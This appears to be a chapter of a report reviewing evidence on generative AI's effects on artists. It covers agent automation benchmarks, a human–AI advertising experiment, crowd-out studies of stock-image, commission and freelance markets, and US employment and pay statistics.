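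Games combine several of these difficulties. One published brief describes *Mega Merge*, a browser game in which matching objects fall into a box and merge into bigger ones. It needed working physics, music, sound effects and controls for phones and computers, all in under 5 MB. At launch, agents could write web games that worked, but the graphics fell short of professional standards. In 2026 the Center still listed playtesting a real-time game among the jobs that a skilled person can do quickly but the models can't do.

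The agents' success rate stayed level or rose slightly as the hours a professional spent on the job increased. The Center gives digital art and coding as examples of work that can take a person hours and a current model minutes. These results give little support to the forecast that AI will take over small art jobs first and large ones later. Success seems to depend more on whether the work has to move, fit together across several files or behave properly when someone uses it.

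### What the index leaves out

The index measures complete automation, which is a much harder standard than usefulness to an artist. An agent that does 90 per cent of a job well and gets the last part wrong scores zero for that job. Some of the failed projects might have been acceptable after an hour's work if an art director had noticed flaws such as the crude prongs and asked for corrections. So an automation rate of 15.8 per cent doesn't mean that the other 84.2 per cent of the work is safe from AI.

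In other ways the test is easier than a real job. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that needs a team or conversation with the client, and they edited each brief to contain everything the agent needed. Real clients often discover what they want only when they see a first version. An illustrator may then spend more time on changes than on the original picture, but the index doesn't include a round of revisions. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026), Brand and Burnham reviewed this index and two similar tests. They concluded that even high scores would not imply full automation of digital professions, because the tasks are too self-contained.

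The projects also cost little by the standards of the film and games industries. Their average price divided by their average time comes to about $22 an hour, less than half the hourly equivalent of the US median wage for effects artists and animators. A character for a big studio's game has to match hundreds of other assets and pass several rounds of approval. The index contains small commissions that one freelancer could finish alone, so its scores are better evidence about the market for such commissions than about studio work.

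Evaluators had a professional's version in front of them when they decided whether a client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned job, so the standard for passing depended partly on that version. An illustrator could still lose a job to an agent that failed the test, because a small business might prefer a mediocre advertisement for $5 to a good one for $200.

### Making advertisements with an AI partner

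The forecast is mostly about people working with AI, and the largest experiment on that is in advertising. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) recruited people in the US through the research platform Prolific in October 2024 and randomly assigned each of them a human or an AI partner. The final sample of 2,234 people was a cross-section of the public, not a group of professional artists.

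Each team had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as it could for a think tank's annual report. Each advertisement had an image, a headline and two pieces of text. Partners shared a screen where both could type, chat and change the picture, choosing from seven stock photos or generating new ones with OpenAI's DALL-E 3. The AI partner ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and could do everything a person could except submit the finished advertisement. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, but 94.5 per cent of those with an AI partner guessed correctly.

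People with AI partners produced 50 per cent more advertisements each. The totals for the two groups, with the rates worked out from them, show what that figure means:

| | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| People | 976 | 1,258 |
| Teams | 493 | 1,258 |
| Advertisements | 3,758 | 7,266 |
| Advertisements per person | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Advertisements per team | 7.6 | 5.8 |

A team of two people made more advertisements than a person with an AI partner, but not twice as many. Ju and Aral conclude that the AI can partly substitute for a second person. But the experiment had no group of people working alone, so it can't show whether the AI partner helped at all. Someone working alone with the stock photos and the image generator might also have made 5.8 advertisements, if much of the difference came from the time pairs of people spent coordinating. Ju and Aral acknowledge this gap and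 point to earlier experiments in which AI tools made individuals more productive.

The change in how people worked is clearer and resembles the forecast. Participants with AI partners sent 56 per cent more messages than those with human partners and made 73 per cent fewer direct edits to the text. The AI partners did 58 per cent of the writing, whereas a partner's share in human pairs necessarily averages 50 per cent. Messages to AI partners contained more instructions and planning and less small talk. For example, one participant asked the AI for a picture of a professional-looking person at a desk and got it, while a participant with a human partner apologised for having gone to get coffee. Within 40 minutes, people with no training as art directors had moved some of their effort from producing work to directing it.

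Results also varied with how participants communicated. Among those with AI partners, people who sent a larger share of task-related messages made advertisements with higher-rated text and images, while more friendly conversation was associated with lower ratings. Human pairs who had more friendly conversation produced more. Participants chose their own style, so these patterns don't prove that style caused the results. For example, people who already use AI a lot may write more businesslike messages and also make better advertisements.

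### Text, pictures and clicks

Another 1,168 people rated the advertisements on a seven-point scale. Text from teams with an AI partner scored 0.32 points higher than text from human pairs, and their images scored 0.14 points lower. Raters said they were about equally likely to click on ads from either kind of team.

Everyone had the same stock photos and image generator, so the lower image score must have come from which pictures the teams chose or what they asked the generator to draw, and those decisions are direction work. Ju and Aral suggest that two people discuss a picture until both find it acceptable, while GPT-4o was poor at judging what looks appealing. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and the researchers expect this weakness to shrink. The result supports the idea that a second person's judgment was useful then, but it is weak evidence about a 2026 system.

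Ju and Aral then ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X in January and February 2025. Users saw them about 4.9 million times and clicked on them 7,546 times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team did equally well on clicks, cost per click and the time visitors spent reading the report. The randomised comparison therefore gives an advertiser no commercial reason to prefer either kind of team, except the cost of making the advertisements.

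The researchers estimate that an AI partner raised clicks by about 1 per cent by improving the text, since each extra point of text quality went with a click rate about 3.5 per cent higher. The average click rate was only 0.14 per cent, so this amounts to one or two extra clicks per 100,000 views. The estimate also assumes that better text caused the extra clicks, but the experiment did not randomly assign text quality.

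### Individual quality and collective variety

An AI partner can improve each advertisement and still make the whole set more alike. To measure this, Ju and Aral used a model that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They averaged the vectors in each group and calculated how far each advertisement lay from its group's average:

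d = 1 − (a · m) / (|a| |m|)

where a is the advertisement's vector and m is the group's average vector. A distance of 0 means that the two point in exactly the same direction. The distance was 0.094 lower for people with AI partners, against a baseline of about 0.30, so their wording was considerably more uniform. Those who left more of the writing to the AI also produced more typical text, with higher quality ratings.

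A client who orders one advertisement may not mind that it resembles thousands of others, and may prefer it because the text is better. The similarity matters more to an agency that needs ten different ideas, or to an industry in which everyone is trying to stand out. Ju and Aral cite earlier work by Padmakumar and He and by Chen and Chan that also found AI assistance made people's output more alike.

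This result is limited as evidence about artists because it covers only the wording, and the result might differ for pictures. Every AI partner was also the same model with much the same instructions, so some of the uniformity may resemble what happens when one copywriter works on every campaign. Studios that fine-tune models on their own art, or use several models, might lose less variety. Ju and Aral suggest that people brainstorm without AI first, then use it to carry out the ideas, but they did not test this.

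### Matching people with AI personalities

*Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) describes a second test in the same sessions. For each of the 1,258 people with an AI partner, Ju and Aral randomly set the AI high or low on five personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, through its instructions. Participants had answered a short questionnaire on the same traits.

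Raters scored advertisements 0.39 standard deviations lower when extraverted people worked with a conscientious AI, and 0.29 lower when conscientious people worked with an agreeable AI. Conscientious people produced better text and images with a conscientious AI. The largest effects remained after the researchers corrected statistically for testing many personality combinations.

One possible reason is that the AI was too compliant. In the chat logs from the three worst combinations, it questioned its partner slightly less and followed instructions slightly more. If so, an inexperienced director may work better with an assistant that sometimes objects. But the differences were small, and the researchers looked for an explanation only after finding the effect.

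### What output gains imply for jobs

At the rates in the experiment, 200 people working in pairs would make about 760 advertisements in one session. About 132 people, each with an AI partner, could make the same number. The work would then need about a third fewer people, assuming lower prices didn't lead clients to buy more advertisements.

Even with demand fixed, the calculation depends on many assumptions. It compares working with an AI to working in pairs, although many freelance illustrators work alone. The participants had an incentive to produce many advertisements in 40 minutes, but an agency artist may spend most of the week waiting for comments, attending meetings and revising one campaign. If making the first version takes a fifth of the artist's time, a 50 per cent gain in output at that stage saves only about 7 per cent of the week.

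The experiment can't show whether professionals would gain more or less than amateurs. An experienced copywriter already writes good headlines and may get little from GPT-4o's text, but an experienced art director could reject its weak pictures faster than a member of the public. The experiment also didn't measure the time spent correcting the system's output, which took 12 hours in the worked example of artists' hours and mattered a lot there. To measure that, researchers would have to give professional artists a current agent and a real commission, then count the hours until the client approved the work.

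The Remote Labor Index also bears on the hope that new tasks will replace the ones artists lose. Mazeika and colleagues point out that when calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, they could retrain for work a calculator could not do. They argue that an agent able to do all 240 projects would probably have such general skills that it could learn many of the new jobs as well. That would weaken one of the main reasons to expect artists' share of spending to recover. With a score of 15.8 per cent, agents are still a long way from that point, so artists who move into new kinds of work have at least some time before the same systems can do it too.

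## What happened in online markets for images and freelance art

Online marketplaces record what buyers chose, while controlled tests show only what a generative system can do with a brief. Several marketplaces went through a sudden change involving generated pictures in 2022 or 2023. Economists have used these changes to measure crowd-out, which is the fall in human-made supply or sales caused by the arrival of generated goods.

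These markets cover stock images, character commissions and small freelance jobs, so the results apply most directly to illustrators and designers who work alone.

### How difference-in-differences works

Most of the studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same time in an unaffected one. A simple before-and-after comparison can't measure crowd-out, because uploads and orders also change with the season, the economy and the site's popularity.

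Suppose a site starts to accept generated landscapes but still refuses generated pictures of branded goods.

| Human-made uploads per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| Branded goods | 500 | 550 | +10% |

If uploads of landscapes would otherwise have grown as fast as uploads of pictures of branded goods, artists would have uploaded 1,100 landscapes. They uploaded 900, so the estimated effect is an 18 per cent fall, almost twice the fall calculated from landscape uploads alone.

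With many weeks of data, researchers fit an equation. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, a study of Chinese art commissions, use this one:

y_it = α_i + δ_t + β · treated_i · after_t + ε_it

Here y_it is the outcome for category i in week t, such as the number of orders. α_i accounts for permanent differences between categories, δ_t accounts for anything that affects every category in a given week, and ε_it is what remains unexplained. Treated_i is 1 for the affected category, and after_t is 1 once the change has happened; each is 0 otherwise. β is the estimated effect.

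Researchers often use the logarithm of the outcome, in which case β has to be converted to a percentage change with the formula 100 × (e^β − 1). In the landscape example, a β of −0.20 converts to −18 per cent. The gap between β and the percentage change widens quickly for larger effects. A β of 1.21, for example, means a rise of 235 per cent, not 121. Some of the best-known figures on AI and art markets are unconverted coefficients, so the percentages below are converted wherever a study gives the coefficient.

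The method assumes that both groups would have changed at the same rate without AI. Researchers can check whether they did so beforehand, but can't prove that this would have continued. The comparison group must also be unaffected by AI, which is hard to guarantee when sellers and buyers can move between categories.

### A stock-image site admits generated pictures

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest stock-image sites, which sells ready-made pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI-generated images if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The site barred AI-generated images from its editorial section, which covers pictures of real brands and pictures for news use.

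Goldberg and Lam used that ban to form a comparison group. They treated each of 1,841 search keywords as a small market. Generated images were allowed under keywords such as "tennis ball" but mostly barred from 395 keywords tied to brands such as Starbucks. The data cover about 3.3 million images from 62,000 sellers. The AI labels are fairly trustworthy, since the site checks submissions and can close the account of a seller who hides the use of AI.

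*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives newer estimates from the same site, and some differ a good deal from the earlier ones.

| Change in markets open to generated images | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Active sellers | +89% | +47% |
| New human-made images | −20% | −15% |
| Active sellers of human-made images | −22% | −29% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
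| Sales of human-made images | −32% | −28% |

*When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) reports that images rose by 78 per cent and sales by 39 per cent. These figures are the unconverted coefficients from the 2025 version.

In both versions of Goldberg and Lam's paper, the market grew while the human-made share of it shrank. The evidence for the decline is stronger than the evidence for the growth. In the 2025 version, Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold but not when, so they assumed that any sale came in the month of publication. When they spread sales over later months, the estimated rise in total sales dropped from 48 to 13 per cent, while the estimated fall in sales of human-made images hardly changed, at 34 per cent.

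Some artists left before generated images competed with theirs on the site. The number of people uploading human-made pictures to the open markets fell by 16 per cent in the six months between the announcement and the start of the policy. These artists may have expected to lose sales or objected to the policy, so part of the measured crowd-out is a response to the decision rather than to the generated images.

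The sellers who left tended to be the weaker ones. Goldberg and Lam measured a picture's quality by how likely it was to sell, as predicted by a model trained on sales from before the change. On the 2026 figures, quality rose by 10 per cent overall and by 2 per cent among human-made images. Goldberg told Waikar that less competitive sellers were being squeezed out, but was not sure that this was a bad thing.

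In the 2025 version, Goldberg and Lam stressed that generated images widened the range on offer. The 2026 abstract instead describes generated images as clustered in a small part of the range of possible images, which may limit their value to buyers, and reports that human makers moved into niches.

### What fixed prices hide

Buyers on this site pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, all at the same price. The seller receives 33 per cent of the net price, or about $1 per image for each month of use on a $30 plan with ten images.

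A seller of generated images therefore can't undercut a photographer, and the photographer can't charge more for work made by hand. Competition instead affects the chance of making a sale. In the 2025 version, the share of new human-made images that sold fell by nearly six percentage points, compared with an average share of 33 per cent.

Because prices were fixed, the study also can't show how much more buyers would purchase if pictures became cheaper, which was the crucial number in the worked example of artists' hours. Total sales rose in this market because buyers had more to choose from. Goldberg and Lam doubt that flexible prices would have protected human makers, since generated images would probably have become cheaper and more attractive to buyers.

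### Niche subjects and pictures of people

In the 2025 version of their paper, Goldberg and Lam also split the keywords by number of images, at the median of 374, and by whether they mainly returned pictures of people.

| Change in open markets | Small | Large | Without people | With people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images | +163% | +85% | +87% | +145% |
| New human-made images | −13% | −25% | −23% | −17% |
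| Total sales | +63% | +35% | +33% | +59% |
| Sales of human-made images | −23% | −38% | −31% | −32% |

Small markets grew fastest. Goldberg and Lam infer that many subjects had few pictures because the pictures were expensive to produce, and that generators removed much of that cost. They call niche markets "particularly at risk" because generated images can take over nearly all new production there. But human creators cut their output more and lost a larger share of their sales in big markets, where they already faced more competition. An illustrator with an unusual subject may compete with more generated images than before and still lose less income than one who draws common subjects.

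The site requires a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture, which a seller may struggle to provide for a generated face that resembles a real person. Goldberg and Lam think this rule helps human artists set their work apart, but their estimates only partly support this. Fewer artists stopped making pictures of people than stopped making other images, but sales of human-made pictures of people fell by about as much as sales of other human-made images.

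### When sellers move between markets

Artists could have biased the result by switching from markets open to generated images to branded pictures, where generated images could not compete. In the landscape example, suppose the 50 extra pictures of branded goods came from landscape artists who had switched. Without AI, uploads of branded goods would have stayed at 500 and landscapes at 1,000. The true fall in landscapes would be 10 per cent, but the method would still give 18 per cent, because each artist who switched lowers the landscape count and raises the branded count it is compared with. Human-made uploads across the whole site would have fallen by only 50 out of 1,500, or about 3 per cent.

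Goldberg and Lam tested for a related problem, that buyers might choose a branded image instead of an open-market one. When they gave more weight to the branded markets whose images least resembled those in each open market, the estimated fall in new human-made images shrank from 20 to 13 per cent, and the fall in the number of people making them shrank from 22 to 17 per cent. When they instead matched markets by their earlier size and sales, the estimated fall in human-made images grew to 30 per cent. Every comparison shows a fall, but its size is uncertain, since the largest estimate is more than twice the smallest.

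Neither test tracks individual sellers, so some may have moved between the groups. Moving is much harder for someone who paints dragons than for a photographer, who can easily shoot a branded coffee cup instead of a plain one.

Artists can also leave a site. A research summary from NYU Stern describes two art platforms, one that launched an image generator and one that banned AI art. Creators became less active on the first and more active on the second. Some of the activity lost on one site may therefore have moved to another, so estimates from a single site can overstate the total loss of human-made art.

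### Anime commissions after the NovelAI leak

On 3 October 2022 the US company behind NovelAI, a subscription writing tool, launched an image generator for anime-style pictures. Three days later hackers stole the model and its training code, and people could then run it on their own computers for free. The leaked model spread quickly in China, where foreign image generators had been hard to access.

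Zhang and colleagues studied Mihuashi, a Chinese site where customers post a description and a budget and artists apply for the job. They compared orders for *tachie*, full-length standing portraits of characters, with orders for wallpapers, which they judged too elaborate for the leaked model. Their data cover 197,068 orders of all kinds from January 2022 to February 2023.

Average prices fell by 47 per cent, orders rose by 235 per cent and revenue rose by 76 per cent, once the reported log coefficients are converted to percentages. The coefficients were reported as if they were already percentages, giving a 64 per cent fall in prices and rises of 121 per cent in orders and 56 per cent in revenue. Those figures can't all be right, because 121 per cent more orders at 64 per cent lower prices would reduce revenue. The converted figures are consistent (0.526 × 3.35 = 1.76).

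This result is weaker support for optimists than it first appears. Dividing the coefficient for orders by the one for price gives an elasticity of about 1.9, well above the 1 at which total artist hours held steady in the simplest version of the worked example. But the average price fell largely because many new customers arrived with small budgets, not simply because the same portrait became cheaper. Prices for personal orders dropped by 63 per cent and their number rose about nineteenfold relative to wallpapers.

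Commercial orders, which are closer to what a game publisher or advertiser buys, changed much less. Relative to wallpapers, their price fell by 9 per cent, their number rose by 48 per cent and their revenue rose by 34 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe commercial *tachie* orders as fairly stable in absolute terms, so much of the apparent growth probably comes from a decline in wallpapers.

Established artists, those who had registered before October 2022, won 97 per cent of the completed orders after the leak, though newcomers had only five months to build a reputation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that customers still needed an artist to make repeated small changes, which the model could not do by itself.

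A more basic weakness is that the study compares a single affected category with a single unaffected one. Anything else that happened to portraits or wallpapers that winter, such as a popular new game, would look like an effect of AI. The reported statistical significance does not rule this out. The prices are also the lower end of what customers said they would pay, and only about a third of orders ended in a finished picture. Among completed orders, prices fell by 39 per cent and revenue almost doubled.

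More revenue doesn't necessarily mean better hourly pay. An artist who earns 39 per cent less per picture earns less per hour unless each picture also takes at least 39 per cent less time, and the site's records don't show how long artists worked.

### Illustrators on Pixiv

The same launch looks worse for artists on Pixiv, a Japanese site where people view anime and manga art for free. Artists use it to build an audience and then sell subscriptions, books or commissions. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) analysed more than 10 million posts there from April 2021 to March 2023.

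One study compared illustrators with comic artists. A comic has to show the same character across panels, but image models of the time changed the character's hair or clothing from one picture to the next. In November 2022, 22 per cent of new illustration posts were AI-generated, compared with 4 per cent of comics.

Illustrators who were already on the site cut their uploads by 10.1 per cent relative to comic artists. Those who mostly posted links to shops or paid subscriptions cut theirs by 14.3 per cent. The most productive 1 per cent cut uploads by about 15 per cent, while the least productive half posted about 7 per cent more. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches or details, but they call this speculative.

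Loss of attention is a likely cause of the fall in uploads. After the launch, bookmarks per illustration fell by about 30 per cent relative to comics. They fell further for characters and series that AI users posted more often. Uploads also fell further for these subjects, but that link was weaker and could be due to chance. The illustrators most exposed to competition from AI images used fewer of the descriptive tags common on AI posts and spread their work over more series.

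At least for the first six months, these results don't fit the forecast that existing artists will become directors of generative systems. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of the established illustrators switched to posting mainly generated pictures, although others may have used AI for sketches that the site had no record of. Almost 90 per cent of the generated posts came from illustrators who joined after the launch. Newcomers who relied on AI uploaded about 15 pictures a month, while established illustrators averaged 1.6.

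The studies of Mihuashi and Pixiv measured different things, so both results can be true. Mihuashi customers want a particular character and ask for changes, which gave artists a role the model couldn't fill. On Pixiv, an illustration competes with every other picture for viewers' attention, much as a stock image does. Finished pictures seem to have been more exposed to competition from AI than commissions were, though five or six months of data from two countries is weak evidence for a general rule.

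### Designers on freelance sites

Clients on freelance sites hire for short projects and can make a different choice for the next one. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes a study of Upwork. The researchers chose a freelance market because AI's early effects may not appear in conventional employment statistics.

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) used the work histories of about 80,000 freelancers on an online freelancing site from January 2022 to April 2023. OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and Midjourney released its own in July. After these releases, freelancers who offered design, image and art services had 2.1 per cent fewer jobs a month than those in less affected occupations, and earned 5.2 per cent less. The average freelancer made about $200 a month on the site, so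 a typical loss was around $10 a month.

Good reviews and high past earnings did not protect freelancers, and the best freelancers may have lost the most. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* reports that each extra 1 per cent of past earnings was associated with a further 0.5 per cent fall in job opportunities and a further 1.7 per cent fall in monthly income. The direction of this relationship is more believable than its size, which can't hold over large differences in earnings. Someone who had earned twice as much would lose most of their income, which is hard to reconcile with an average loss of 5 per cent.

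One explanation Hui and colleagues offer is that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong freelancers. In Autor and Thompson's terms, AI would then be doing the expert part of the job, which tends to lower pay.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that posts for graphic design and 3D modelling jobs fell by 17 per cent after image generators arrived. But Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, found no clear effect on image work at a leading freelance site between September 2021 and August 2023. They estimated the effects of the arrival of public image generators, which they date to July 2022, and the launch of ChatGPT that November separately. The coefficients are in logarithms, with standard errors in brackets.

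| Outcome for image work | After image generators | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs posted | −0.002 (0.040) | −0.054 (0.034) |
| Bids by freelancers | +0.085 (0.057) | −0.062 (0.047) |
| Value of transactions | −0.150 (0.139) | −0.078 (0.096) |
| Bids per job | +0.023 (0.060) | +0.068 (0.042) |

None of these estimates is statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out an effect. The 95 per cent range for jobs posted after ChatGPT runs from a fall of 11 per cent to a rise of 1 per cent. It includes a loss as small as the one Hui and colleagues measured, but excludes a fall of 17 per cent. For the value of transactions after image generators appeared, the range is so wide, from −34 to +13 per cent, that we can learn almost nothing from the estimate. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found a clear fall of about 20 per cent in posted jobs in categories more exposed to language models.

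### Why the estimates differ

The studies disagree partly because Demirci, Hannane and Zhu counted job posts, whereas Hui and colleagues counted jobs per freelancer. If a fifth of the jobs disappear and a fifth of the designers leave, the number of jobs per remaining designer doesn't change. Hui and colleagues could only see freelancers whose profiles were still active in April 2023, so they missed anyone who had already closed an account. Their figure of 2 per cent therefore probably understates how much work disappeared from the site, though it may overstate what designers lost overall, since some could have found clients elsewhere.

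The choice of comparison group can also bias the estimates. A study that compares designers with other freelancers will understate the damage to designers if the others are also losing work, and ChatGPT was reducing demand for writers and programmers after November 2022. On Pixiv, the comparison could instead exaggerate the gap between illustrations and comics, because viewers who tired of generated illustrations might have turned to comics.

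The estimates also differ partly because the studies sampled different artists. Kim and colleagues note that earlier studies of popular and highly productive creators found falls in uploads of 21 to 38 per cent, compared with 10 per cent across the illustrators on Pixiv. The larger figures may be right for those creators, but they shouldn't be applied to everyone who posts pictures online.

Most of the data are also old. The records from Mihuashi, Pixiv and Upwork end between February and April 2023, and those of Liu and colleagues end in August 2023. Only the stock-image data run into 2024. All of the data predate current video models and the image generator that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in March 2025. The freelance data end more than two years before the best AI agent successfully completed even 2.5 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

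Some findings depend on the limits of older models. Comic artists made a good comparison group because generators couldn't keep a character consistent, and demand for commissions stayed steady because generators couldn't revise a picture on request. Reference images, inpainting and fine-tuning have since reduced both problems. Repeating these studies with today's models might well show losses among comic artists and fewer commissions.

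### Sales data up to 2026

Much newer sales data exist for books. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels in popular genres and matched them to daily Amazon sales up to June 2026. None of the books disclosed whether AI had written any of the text.

Books with more than 25 per cent AI text made up a larger share of titles than of sales, so they sold worse on average than other books. Their share of sales still grew over time, and they displaced a growing number of books without detected AI text from the top places. The number of books with sales in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold over the period while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so average revenue per title fell by about 54 per cent. Some of that fall came from new authors, whether or not they used AI, because their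 titles sell few copies.

Books without AI text lost the most ground in genres where AI had spread furthest, especially where many titles were in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's flat-rate reading subscription. Subscribers pay nothing extra for another book, just as subscribers to the stock-image site pay the same for every picture within their allowance. In both markets, human makers can't win back customers by charging less, and sellers who use AI can offer far more titles or pictures for the same effort. Commissions for a particular character work differently, so the books are a better guide to the future of stock illustration than to the future of custom work.

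## Employment, pay and hiring statistics

National statistics cover salaried artists who don't appear on freelance sites, and the newest figures run to mid-2026. But they describe whole occupations, so a fall in animators' jobs could reflect AI, a bad year for films, or both.

### Makridis's study of American artists

The closest study of artists' jobs and pay is *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (2025), by Christos Makridis of Arizona State University. Makridis tested whether artistic occupations more exposed to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, did worse than less exposed ones after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The *Journal of Cultural Economics* published the paper in 2026.

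Makridis used two official US sources for 2017 to 2024. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) come from employers and count payroll jobs. The American Community Survey collects data from households, so it also includes freelancers. Makridis measured AI use with a Gallup panel that surveyed workers repeatedly from 2023 to 2025.

The exposure index from Eloundou and colleagues (2024) runs from 0 to 1. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis gives scores of about 0.70 for composers and music directors, 0.54 for effects artists and animators, 0.50 for art directors, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers. Many of these scores are hard to reconcile with the old view, described in *GenAI and Creative Labor* (*Work and Occupations*, 2026), that human judgement and expression protect creative work from automation.

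The method is difference-in-differences with a sliding scale in place of affected and unaffected groups. In simplified form, the equation is

y_ot = α_o + δ_t + β_t · E_o + ε_ot

where y_ot is an outcome such as the logarithm of earnings in occupation o and year t, E_o is the exposure score, and α_o, δ_t and ε_ot have the same roles as in the equation for Chinese art commissions. β_t is the extra change by year t that goes with a score of 1 instead of 0. Effects artists score 0.50 more than dancers, so the predicted gap between those two groups is half of β_t.

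Makridis found no clear fall in earnings. The estimates from employers' data were slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the household data, artists in occupations more exposed to generative AI earned modestly more in 2023, but part of that gain faded in 2024. Employment in more exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023 in some versions of the analysis but not in others.

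Hours changed more clearly, rising from 2022 and staying higher through 2024. In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis suggests that artists may be doing more rounds of revision and experimentation, so far without higher average pay. This is less reassuring than the result for earnings alone, because an artist who works 5 per cent more hours for the same annual income earns nearly 5 per cent less per hour.

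About one in four artists in the Gallup panel said they used AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall. They used it mostly for ideas, drafts, learning, collaboration and basic tasks, and less for finished work. Frequent users reported both more job satisfaction and more burnout, but much of that pattern disappeared once Makridis controlled for stable differences between individuals. Demanding jobs may attract people who use AI a lot.

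### What the study could have missed

The index scores exposure to language models, but illustrators and effects artists compete mainly with image and video models. An occupation can therefore have a low score and still face strong competition from generated pictures. If image generators hurt low-scoring artists as much as language models hurt high-scoring ones, β_t would be zero even though both groups had lost work. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, that exposure explains some, but far from all, of the variation in AI adoption between occupations.

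Art directors and animators have almost the same score, so the study can't test whether AI favours direction work over production work.

The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Dancers and actors, who score low on the exposure index, lost much of their work when theatres closed in 2020 and then regained it. Their recovery could make job growth among more exposed artists look weak in 2023. The rise in hours is hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because hours began rising in 2022 and ChatGPT appeared only a month before that year ended.

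Payroll data also leave out most of the people concerned. WageDex's *Art Director Job Outlook*, which republishes official figures, lists 140,200 art directors' jobs in the US in 2025, of which the employer survey counted only 53,070. The household survey fills part of this gap, but it still counts a freelancer who has lost half of their clients as working. A freelancer who takes a job outside the arts is no longer included in artists' average pay, so that average rises if the lowest earners leave first.

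The national data end in 2024, before today's video models were released. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), Makridis says that the research covers generative AI's early days and that the technology's effects may change. The research is good evidence that artists' pay had not suddenly collapsed by 2024, but weak evidence about 2026.

### Official counts and projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects jobs for effects artists and animators to fall by only about 100 between 2025 and 2035. It says AI speeds up some animation and effects tasks, which "may dampen demand for this occupation". The table compares its latest projections, taken partly from WageDex, with earlier ones. The earlier figure for graphic designers is from O*NET OnLine's *Wisconsin Employment Trends*, and the pay column shows median wages in May 2024 and May 2025.

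| Occupation | Earlier job projection | Projection for 2025–35 | Change in median pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art directors | +4% (2024–34) | +4.2% | +3.4% |
| Effects artists and animators | +4% (2023–33) | −0.3% | +2.2% |
| Graphic designers | +2% (2024–34) | −1.7% | +2.7% |
| All occupations | +3% (2024–34) | +3.5% | +3.0% |

The BLS also projects a 4.0 per cent rise for producers and directors and a 2.9 per cent fall for fine artists, a category that includes illustrators. The BLS outlook has therefore worsened for people who make pictures but hardly changed for those who direct the work, which is broadly consistent with the forecast.

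These numbers only weakly support the forecast, however. The BLS had already projected 4 per cent growth for art directors a year earlier, and it attributed that growth to demand from online advertising, video and internet design, not AI. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that staff considered image and video generation, and that arts and media occupations were among those whose projections they changed most. But they generally adjust a projection only when they have convincing evidence. According to BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026), the method assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace and probably won't give reasonable results if progress is much faster.

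The differences in pay growth are too small to support a conclusion. The BLS also combines three years of employer responses in each annual estimate, so a sudden fall in wages would take time to appear.

Figures for whole industries are even harder to apply to artists. BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that the information industry lost jobs in August while the whole economy gained 162,000, but that industry includes telecoms and publishing as well as film. Film and video companies employ only about 5,200 effects artists and animators, a tenth of all people in those jobs. Advertising and public relations firms employed about 13,500 art directors in 2024, also a tenth of all art directors.

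Low pay for artists in Europe long predates generative AI. Laliotis and Makridis found in *La Bohème?* that artists ranked almost half a decile below other salaried workers in the wage distribution between 2009 and 2023, after adjusting for demographic differences.

### Job postings for production and direction roles

Job postings allow a more direct test of the forecast, because job titles often separate the people who make assets from those who direct the work. Bloomberry's *What impact is AI having on the job market?* covers nearly 180 million postings worldwide, taken from employers' websites between January 2023 and October 2025. It sorts them into 650 job titles, using a model trained for the task, and compares each year with the one before.

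Job postings for computer graphic artists, a group that includes 3D, technical and effects artists, fell by 12 per cent in 2024 and a further 33 per cent in 2025, a combined fall of 41 per cent. All job postings fell by 8 per cent in 2025. Postings for creative directors, creative managers and creative producers did much better than those for graphic artists. Across all fields, postings fell by 1.7 per cent for senior leaders, 5.7 per cent for managers and 9 per cent for other staff.

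Studios would produce this pattern if they were replacing production work with AI and keeping direction work, but an ordinary downturn could produce it too, because a studio that cancels a game or halves its crew may still need an art director. Other large falls in the same data may have nothing to do with AI. Postings for corporate compliance specialists dropped by 29 per cent, which Bloomberry attributes to weaker enforcement of regulations.

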